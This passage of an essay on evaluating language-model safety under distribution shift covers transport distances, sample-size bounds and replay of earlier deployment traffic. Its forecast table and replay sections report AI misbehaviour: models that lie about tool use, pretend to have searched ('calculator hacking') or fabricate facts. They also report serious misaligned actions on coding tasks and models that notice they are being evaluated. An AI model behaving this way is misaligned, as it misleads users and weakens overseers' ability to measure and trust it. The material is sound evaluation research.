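Within each type of shift, Seegmiller and Preum found that larger shifts tended to come with higher loss rates. As the gap between the training and evaluation periods grew, MAUVE similarity fell and the loss rate rose. Among regions, Tokyo and California had unusually similar prompts, with a MAUVE of 0.54. Models trained on Tokyo prompts lost 77% of the comparisons on Californian prompts, compared with a regional average of 88%.

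Measured distance does not track loss rate across different types of shift. Shifts between user groups are smaller than shifts over time, but their loss rate is about twice as high. User groups and regions have almost the same loss rate, although their MAUVE scores are 0.61 and 0.05. The Tokyo and California pair has the same MAUVE score as the average shift over time, but its loss rate is 77% rather than 44%. The Δ-score and the study's other two measures, which use word overlap and the model's ability to predict the prompts, also rank user-group shifts as the smallest, so the mismatch is not unique to MAUVE. A developer who used shifts over time to predict loss from distance would badly underestimate the loss from a new group of users.

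Part of this reversal probably comes from the design of the comparison. For shifts over time, the oracle trains on all prompts up to the evaluation period, including the months the other model trained on. If the other model trains on months 0 to 2 and the oracle on months 0 to 5, about half of the oracle's data comes from the same months, so the two models are similar and neither should perform much better. For user groups and regions, however, the two models train on separate groups.

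The study also differs from a safety evaluation in other ways:

- The loss rate compares two models on the same prompts, whereas R_Q − R_P compares one model on two sets of prompts. A model could answer new prompts just as well as old ones and still lose to a specialist.
- GPT-4o judged helpfulness, accuracy and detail, not safety. Seegmiller and Preum also started from a version of WildChat without its toxic conversations, so the prompts most relevant to safety were missing.
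- The regional shift may partly reflect language. One of their examples from Paris is in French, although they had selected conversations classified as English.

MAUVE is also not a transport distance, because it depends on how many prompts fall into each cluster and not on how far apart the clusters are. If two prompt sets share no clusters, MAUVE is close to 0 whether the sets are near each other or far apart. W_1 would distinguish these cases, so it might have ranked the shifts differently. But W_1 also depends only on the prompts, so it can't reflect how much a model loses by training on the wrong group.

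### Safety benchmarks and user traffic

Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection of conversations. The average similarity between two benchmark prompts was 0.18 by shared words and 0.19 by a neural embedding model. Between a benchmark prompt and a user query, the averages were 0.057 and 0.055. The benchmarks therefore cover a narrow range of requests that is quite different from ordinary use.

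Kaur also reports sliced Wasserstein distances. This method projects both sets of prompts onto a line in a random direction, computes the Wasserstein distance there, and averages the results over many directions. On a line, an optimal pairing for samples of equal size matches their values in order from smallest to largest, so the calculation needs only sorting. The distances between benchmarks and user queries ranged from 0.014 to 0.020, and those between the benchmarks from 0.014 to 0.022. By this measure, the two safety tests are about as far from each other as they are from ordinary conversation.

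Sliced distances cannot replace W_1 in a bound, because they never exceed it. Projecting two points onto a line cannot move them farther apart, so the average distance under any coupling is no larger on the line than in the full space. This holds for every direction, so it also holds for the average over directions.

The sliced distance falls far short of W_1 in high dimensions. The embedding model Kaur used represents each text by 384 numbers. If all prompts shift by the same amount in one direction, a random line is nearly perpendicular to the shift, and the sliced distance is about 4% of W_1. A sliced distance between 0.014 and 0.020 would then correspond to a W_1 between 0.34 and 0.49.

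#### What the similarities imply for W_1

If the embeddings have length 1, Kaur's average similarities give a rough upper bound on W_1. With an average similarity of 0.055, the average squared distance between a random benchmark prompt and a random user query is 2 − 2 × 0.055 = 1.89, so the average distance is at most √1.89, or about 1.38. W_1 is the smallest average distance over all couplings, including this independent one, so it cannot be larger than that.

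Comparing average positions along the direction of the average benchmark embedding gives a lower bound on W_1. The average similarity between benchmark prompts is the squared length of their average embedding, so the benchmark's average position is √0.19 = 0.44. The user queries' average position is 0.055/0.44 = 0.13, which is 0.31 lower. Position along a fixed direction has Lipschitz constant 1, so by duality W_1 is at least 0.31.

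This already makes the bound useless in many cases. If two prompts have a cosine similarity of 0.96 and the model always fails on one and never on the other, L is at least 3.5. L × W_1 is then at least 1.1, so the bound allows any failure rate. Using the sliced distance of 0.020 instead would give 0.07, an apparent but unjustified limit of 7 percentage points.

Kaur's comparison has no failure rates for the user queries, so it cannot show whether distance predicts a change in failures. The queries also represent ordinary use, while real deployment traffic includes attempts to misuse the model. Kaur stresses that an adversarial benchmark could be far from ordinary traffic and close to real attacks. Measuring the distance to real attacks requires a large collection of real attack prompts, and Kaur knows of no public one.

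### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have compared a Sinkhorn distance between two sets of prompts with the measured change in a language model's harm rate. Researchers could do this by choosing many pairs of prompt sets, sending both sets in each pair to the same model, scoring the responses with the same judge, and comparing the change in harm rate with the distance.

The judge would have to stay fixed, because a change in its instructions can easily hide the effect. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* reports that rewording the instructions alone moved the measured harm rate by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Sampling also adds noise. If the true harm rate is 10% in both sets and each set has 500 independent prompts, the difference between the two measured rates has a standard error of 1.9 percentage points.

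The pairs should also cover different types of shift. An experiment that only made one type of shift more severe could produce a high correlation, as in the synthetic tests of TRACE, but miss a reversal like the one between user groups and time periods. To test the bound as well as the correlation, the researchers would have to fix L before scoring the second set in each pair, then count how often the change in error exceeded L times the distance.

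## When is testing on deployment prompts better than a bound?

The missing experiment would require scoring a model's responses to deployment prompts. A developer who can do that has little use for the bound, because the share of failures in a random sample of deployment prompts is an unbiased estimate of R_Q.

Testing on deployment prompts is unusually easy with generative models, because the developer can run an unreleased model on any prompt and a judge can score the response immediately. Computing W_1 for the transport bound also takes a sample of deployment prompts, so the bound saves only the scoring.

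### How many responses to score

If the failure rate is p, a sample of n independent prompts produces no failures with probability (1 − p)^n. Kaur calculates that an evaluator needs 299 prompts to keep this probability below 5% for a failure rate of 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%, or about 3/p. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate after a test with no failures falls from the 0.57% given earlier for 520 prompts to 0.14% for 2,100. These limits apply to R_Q if the prompts are a random sample of deployment prompts.

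When some responses fail, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent values between 0 and 1, shows with 95% confidence that R_Q is at most the measured rate plus √(1.5/n). Scoring 10,000 responses gives a margin of 1.2 percentage points. The earlier transport bound, with 10,000 prompts on each side, a plan cost of 0.40 and L = 0.5, allowed a change of 22 points, which is about the margin from scoring 32 responses.

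By the same formula, a transport bound that allows a change of B is about as precise as scoring 1.5/B² responses. That is 150 responses for a bound of 10 percentage points, 600 for 5 points and 15,000 for 1 point.

Both calculations assume independent prompts. When prompts come in groups, such as several from one conversation, Kaur divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average group size and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a group. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, 520 prompts are equivalent to about 274 independent ones, so the limit after a clean result rises from 0.57% to roughly 1.1%.

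The evaluator also has to count responses rather than prompts, since R_Q is the rate at which users receive failing responses. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, which reports a harmful response to 4 of 328 prompts, with five responses sampled for each prompt. If each of the four prompts had one harmful response, the rate per response was 0.24%. If all five responses to each of the four were harmful, it was 1.2%. The card doesn't give enough detail to tell where in this range the rate was.

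### Replaying an earlier model's traffic

Before release, a new model has no deployment prompts, so the developer has to use prompts from another source. The closest substitute is usually the traffic of the model being replaced.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They drew random user messages from ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, kept the conversation up to that message, and had the new model write the next response. A judge model then checked the response for 20 kinds of failure. After release, they ran the same judge on the new model's real traffic and compared the failure rates. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series.

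The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 responses. Williams and colleagues made them from GPT-5.2's traffic and fixed them after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at the outcomes. "Calculator hacking" means that the model uses the browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search.

| Kind of failure | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
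|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5 across the releases studied. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4, for calculator hacking, was too low by a factor of 21. The absolute errors were small, and the largest, for fabricated facts, was 0.2 percentage points. The forecasts came with no guarantee that the error would be this small, and a transport bound could give one only if L × W_1 were 0.002 or less.

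Replay also predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of the 13 cases where a harmful-content category's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual test, made of difficult prompts that had caused failures before, was right in 7. Three of the usual test's six misses were ties on extremism, where it had found no failures in either model, so the comparison is a little unfair to it.

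Replay found it harder to beat the assumption that each category's rate would stay the same as the previous model's. For GPT-5.4, replay gave the better forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the ones a developer most needs to forecast.

#### Does the model notice the replay?

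Replayed conversations largely lack the cues that reveal ordinary tests to be tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether a transcript came from an evaluation, it classified 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of replayed traffic as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of every group of conventional tests.

Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files, websites and other tools that have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the evaluation is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to simulate the tools' replies. With no extra information, a judge mistook the simulated runs for real ones 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool replies and read-only access to network services, the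 rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the runs were indistinguishable.

A later replay was less convincing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports replaying 54,218 coding tasks from the company's own staff and finding 34 serious misaligned actions by GPT-6 Astra and 73 by the older GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. In tasks where neither model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. The replay therefore supports the ranking of the two models more than it supports either rate as a forecast.

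### Limited releases and public logs

A limited release supplies prompts that people wrote for the new model. After incidents with a long-running model, OpenAI paused the model's internal deployment and turned the observed failures into new tests. It found that improving on those tests led to safer behaviour in production. But early users may differ from later ones. The Astra system card warns that replaying staff tasks does not directly measure safety for outside customers, because their traffic is different.

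Outside evaluators rarely have access to private traffic and may have to use public logs. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, had five OpenAI models answer about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection that Seegmiller and Preum also used, and compared the failure rates with those in real traffic. They found that 95% of the estimates were within a factor of 11 of the real rates. Errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of failure most closely tied to tools and agents as for the rest. WildChat is two to three years older than the real traffic, and most of its conversations are short.

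In the study by Williams and colleagues, forecasts were off by an average factor of 1.75 with recent private traffic and 2.44 with WildChat, a smaller gap than one might expect. Nobody appears to have published a transport distance between WildChat and the private traffic. OpenAI already has the prompts and failure rates for both, so it could run much of the missing experiment by computing the distances.

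### Users change their behaviour with the model

Replay estimates the failure rate on old prompts, while R_Q depends on what users will send to the new model. If the new model can book flights, users will ask it to, but the old log will contain few such requests. In a logged conversation, the user's later messages also respond to the old model's replies, so replay misses any difference in how the user would have responded to the new model.

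When failures are rare, a small share of new requests can greatly change the overall failure rate. Suppose the replay shows a failure rate of 0.1%, but 3% of the new traffic is of a kind absent from the log. The rest of the traffic contributes about 0.1 percentage points, and the new 3% could add anywhere from 0 to 3 points. We can't use a transport distance to determine that amount in advance, because computing the distance would require a sample of the same unseen prompts.

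Williams and colleagues measured how much the change in prompts mattered for GPT-5.4 by using it to replay both GPT-5.2's traffic and its own, so that only the prompts differed. The failure rates on the two sets differed by at most a factor of about 2.5. The larger errors came from the simulation, which did not fully match the conditions of real use. A transport distance between the two sets of traffic could therefore at best have bounded the smaller part of the worst errors. A replay can separate the effect of a change in prompts from that of a change in g in the same way for any evaluation.

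These were successive chat models with similar uses, and Williams and colleagues caution that their results provide little evidence about a sudden increase in a model's capabilities. They also found that failure rates often varied more from week to week within one deployment than between one model and the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain some of the weekly variation. They suggest replaying the most recent traffic. More direct evidence on changing use may come from a pilot in which Anthropic analysed about 250,000 coding conversations for METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic chose a period spanning a model release so that METR could compare usage before and after.

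Replay is also unlikely to catch very rare failures. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure anything less frequent than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. To find it, people or programs have to search for it deliberately, which can show that the failure is possible but not how often users will encounter it.

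### When scoring is expensive

A judge model can score thousands of responses cheaply, but some evaluations need a panel of chemists or an agent task that runs for days, so they may have far fewer scored responses. With 100 scored responses, the Hoeffding margin is 12 percentage points, and a transport bound could be tighter only if L × W_1 were below 0.12. W_1 was at least 0.31 for the benchmark prompts and user queries that Kaur compared, if the embeddings have length 1, so L would have to be below 0.4. The pairs of prompts examined earlier suggest a much larger L.

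Distances are more useful for deciding which responses to score. Suppose 5% of the traffic is far from every test prompt and fails 20% of the time, while the other 95% fails 0.1% of the time. The overall failure rate is 1.1%. Scoring 400 random responses estimates this rate with a standard error of 0.52 percentage points. Scoring 200 from each group and weighting the two results by 5% and 95% cuts the standard error to 0.26 points, which would take about 1,600 responses with random sampling.

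This estimate is unbiased even if the embedding is poor, as long as the evaluator samples at random within each group and knows each group's share of the traffic. A poor embedding only makes the sampling less efficient, whereas underestimating L can make a transport bound false.

Other methods can choose the groups. OpenAI's LASER combines simple classifiers on embeddings with reasoning models to find the most valuable data for a safety evaluation. If a method like this selects likely failures more often, the evaluator has to know each prompt's chance of selection and correct for it, or the measured failure rate will be too high.

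### Deciding when to retest

After release, a developer can compare each week's prompts with those already tested, without scoring anything. The Sinkhorn divergence suits this comparison because an alarm only requires a number that is near zero when nothing has changed, not an upper bound on W_1.

To set the alarm's threshold, the developer pools the old and new prompts, splits them at random many times and computes S_ε for each split. If S_ε between the actual old and new prompts is larger than for 99% of the random splits, the prompts have probably changed. A weekly test at this threshold would raise a false alarm about once every two years.

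The alarm can miss a small group of new prompts, since S_ε barely changes when ε is large and only 1% of prompts shift. Counting the prompts that are far from every tested one helps, because 1% of 10,000 prompts is 100, enough to notice and read. The alarm can also go off without any rise in failures when topics change harmlessly, as they might at the start of the school year.

Neither measure reflects changes to the model, its tools or its system prompt, so any such change should trigger a retest by itself. If the developer can easily score responses, they may not need the distance. When 1% of responses are failures, scoring 299 random responses each week gives a 95% chance of finding at least one that week, whatever the cause.

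### Choosing test prompts by Sinkhorn divergence

Suppose a developer has a large pool of user prompts and can score only a few. *Low-Budget Active Learning Through Entropic Optimal Transport* (Hajal, Besançon and Malick, 2026) addresses the similar problem of choosing a few examples for experts to label so that a classifier trained on them does well on the whole pool. Its method picks the set of examples whose distribution has the smallest Sinkhorn divergence from the pool.

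The entropic cost OT_ε would be the wrong choice because of its pull towards the middle, described earlier. In one example, a pool has ten points at −1, ten at 1 and one outlier at 0. The best two-point summary is clearly one point from each cluster. But with squared distance as the cost and a large ε, OT_ε is about 1.95 for that summary and 0.95 for the outlier alone, so minimising it selects the outlier, which resembles nothing else in the pool. Minimising S_ε selects one point from each cluster for every ε.

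Checking every possible selection would take far too long, so their algorithm works in two stages:

1. It lets every point in the pool have a fractional weight. The exact solution to this easier problem is useless, because it gives all points the same weight. But the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a standard optimisation method, approaches it by mixing a limited number of real selections, and some of those are good.
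2. It improves each of these selections by swapping one chosen point for one unchosen point at a time. Sinkhorn's algorithm supplies the slopes that indicate which swap looks best. The swaps stop when a selection repeats, and the algorithm keeps the best selection it has found.

In experiments on images and brain recordings, classifiers trained on these selections were at least as accurate as those from earlier methods. Hajal and colleagues did not test prompts or estimate the failure rate of a fixed model.

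#### The bound for a selection

Their theorem limits the difference between the average loss on the pool and on the selection. For failure rates it becomes

R_pool − R_selection ≤ L × √(S_ε + V_selection + V_pool),

where S_ε uses squared distance and V is a set's variance, the average squared distance of its prompts from their mean.

The proof can use the earlier repair, which adds the self-costs back to S_ε to recover OT_ε. Because the cost is now squared, the average distance is at most the square root of OT_ε. Each self-cost is at most 2V, the average squared distance between two random prompts from the same set, so half of it is at most V.

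The variance terms make this bound very loose. Kaur found an average similarity of 0.19 between benchmark prompts, which corresponds to a variance of about 0.81 for embeddings of length 1. For a pool like that, even a selection that perfectly matched it would have a bound of L × √1.62, or 1.27 × L. The bound would be vacuous for any L of 0.79 or more. An evaluator could instead use the actual self-costs or compute W_1 between the selection and the pool. Both sets are fully known, so there is no sampling error.

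When measuring a failure rate, a random sample has the advantage that its margin doesn't depend on L. A selection with a small divergence may give a more accurate estimate if failures vary smoothly with topic, but the scores can't be used to check whether they do. Such a selection also tends to leave out small groups. With 100 prompts, each represents 1% of the traffic, so a kind of attack that makes up 0.1% will probably have no prompt. This method is better for adding variety to a test than for replacing the random sample.

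### Reweighting an existing test

Reweighting requires no new scoring. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) gives new weights to labelled examples so that chosen averages match those of the unlabelled deployment data. Of the weights that achieve this, it picks those with the smallest relative entropy from the original data. Despite the word "entropic" in its title, the method changes only the examples' weights and uses no transport plan.

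Suppose 10% of the test prompts involve tools, and the model fails on 6% of those and 1% of the rest. The test failure rate is 1.5%. If half of deployment traffic involves tools, reweighting the test results to match raises the estimate to 3.5%. Unlike a transport bound, reweighting predicts whether the failure rate will go up or down.

Apart from sampling error, the estimate is correct if the failure probability is a linear function of the matched features. Otherwise it can be too high or too low. The weights also make the estimate less precise. In the example, 1,000 test prompts would be about as informative as 360 equally weighted ones.

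Like importance weighting, the method needs overlap between the test prompts and the deployment traffic. If 5% of users write in Turkish and no test prompt is in Turkish, no weighting of the test prompts can match that share. The evaluator can see this problem if language is one of the matched features, but otherwise the method may return an estimate that ignores those users. The paper's experiments use tabular data, where the features are ready-made columns, while someone evaluating a model on prompts would have to choose the features.

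### A procedure for an evaluator

This example combines these tools, using invented numbers. A developer has a safety test of 10,000 prompts and a random sample of 10,000 recent conversations with the previous model. The developer can score about 3,300 responses from the new model.

1. **Embed the prompts.** The developer chooses one embedding model in advance, gives it everything that the language model will read, and scales the results to length 1. Inputs that exceed the embedding model's length limit need separate treatment.
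2. **Compare the two sets.** At a small ε, S_ε is 0.21, while random splits of the pooled prompts never exceed 0.04. The test clearly does not represent the traffic. The plan cost is 0.60, and the one-sided limit raises it to 0.635.
3. **Find the novel prompts.** About 4% of the traffic is farther than a chosen threshold from every test prompt. The developer reads some of these prompts to see what they are.
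4. **Replay a random sample.** The new model answers 3,000 of the conversations under conditions as close as possible to real use, and 6 responses fail. The failure rate is 0.20%, with an exact 95% upper limit of 0.39%.
5. **Score more of the novel prompts.** The developer draws 300 further novel prompts from the log, and 6 responses fail, a rate of 2%. Novel prompts therefore account for about 0.08 percentage points of the 0.20%.
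6. **Check the transport bound.** Repeated responses to pairs of similar prompts show that L is at least 3.5. Multiplying by 0.635 gives 2.2, so the bound allows any failure rate.

The developer can then report:

| Output | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate in the replay | 0.20% | Estimate |
| Upper limit on that rate | 0.39% | Guarantee for the replayed traffic, at 95% confidence |
| Upper limit for novel prompts | 3.9% | Guarantee for that group, at 95% confidence |
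| Share of novel prompts | 4% | Diagnostic |
| S_ε, compared with random splits | 0.21 against 0.04 | Diagnostic |
| L × upper limit on W_1 | at least 2.2 | Would be a guarantee if L were known, but vacuous here |

The two guarantees assume independent prompts, and they hold only for the judge, time period and simulated conditions used in the replay. They do not cover what users will do with the new model. After the model is released, the developer should score a fresh random sample with the same judge and use it as the reference for the weekly alarm. This sample also gives a limit on the real R_Q for that period.
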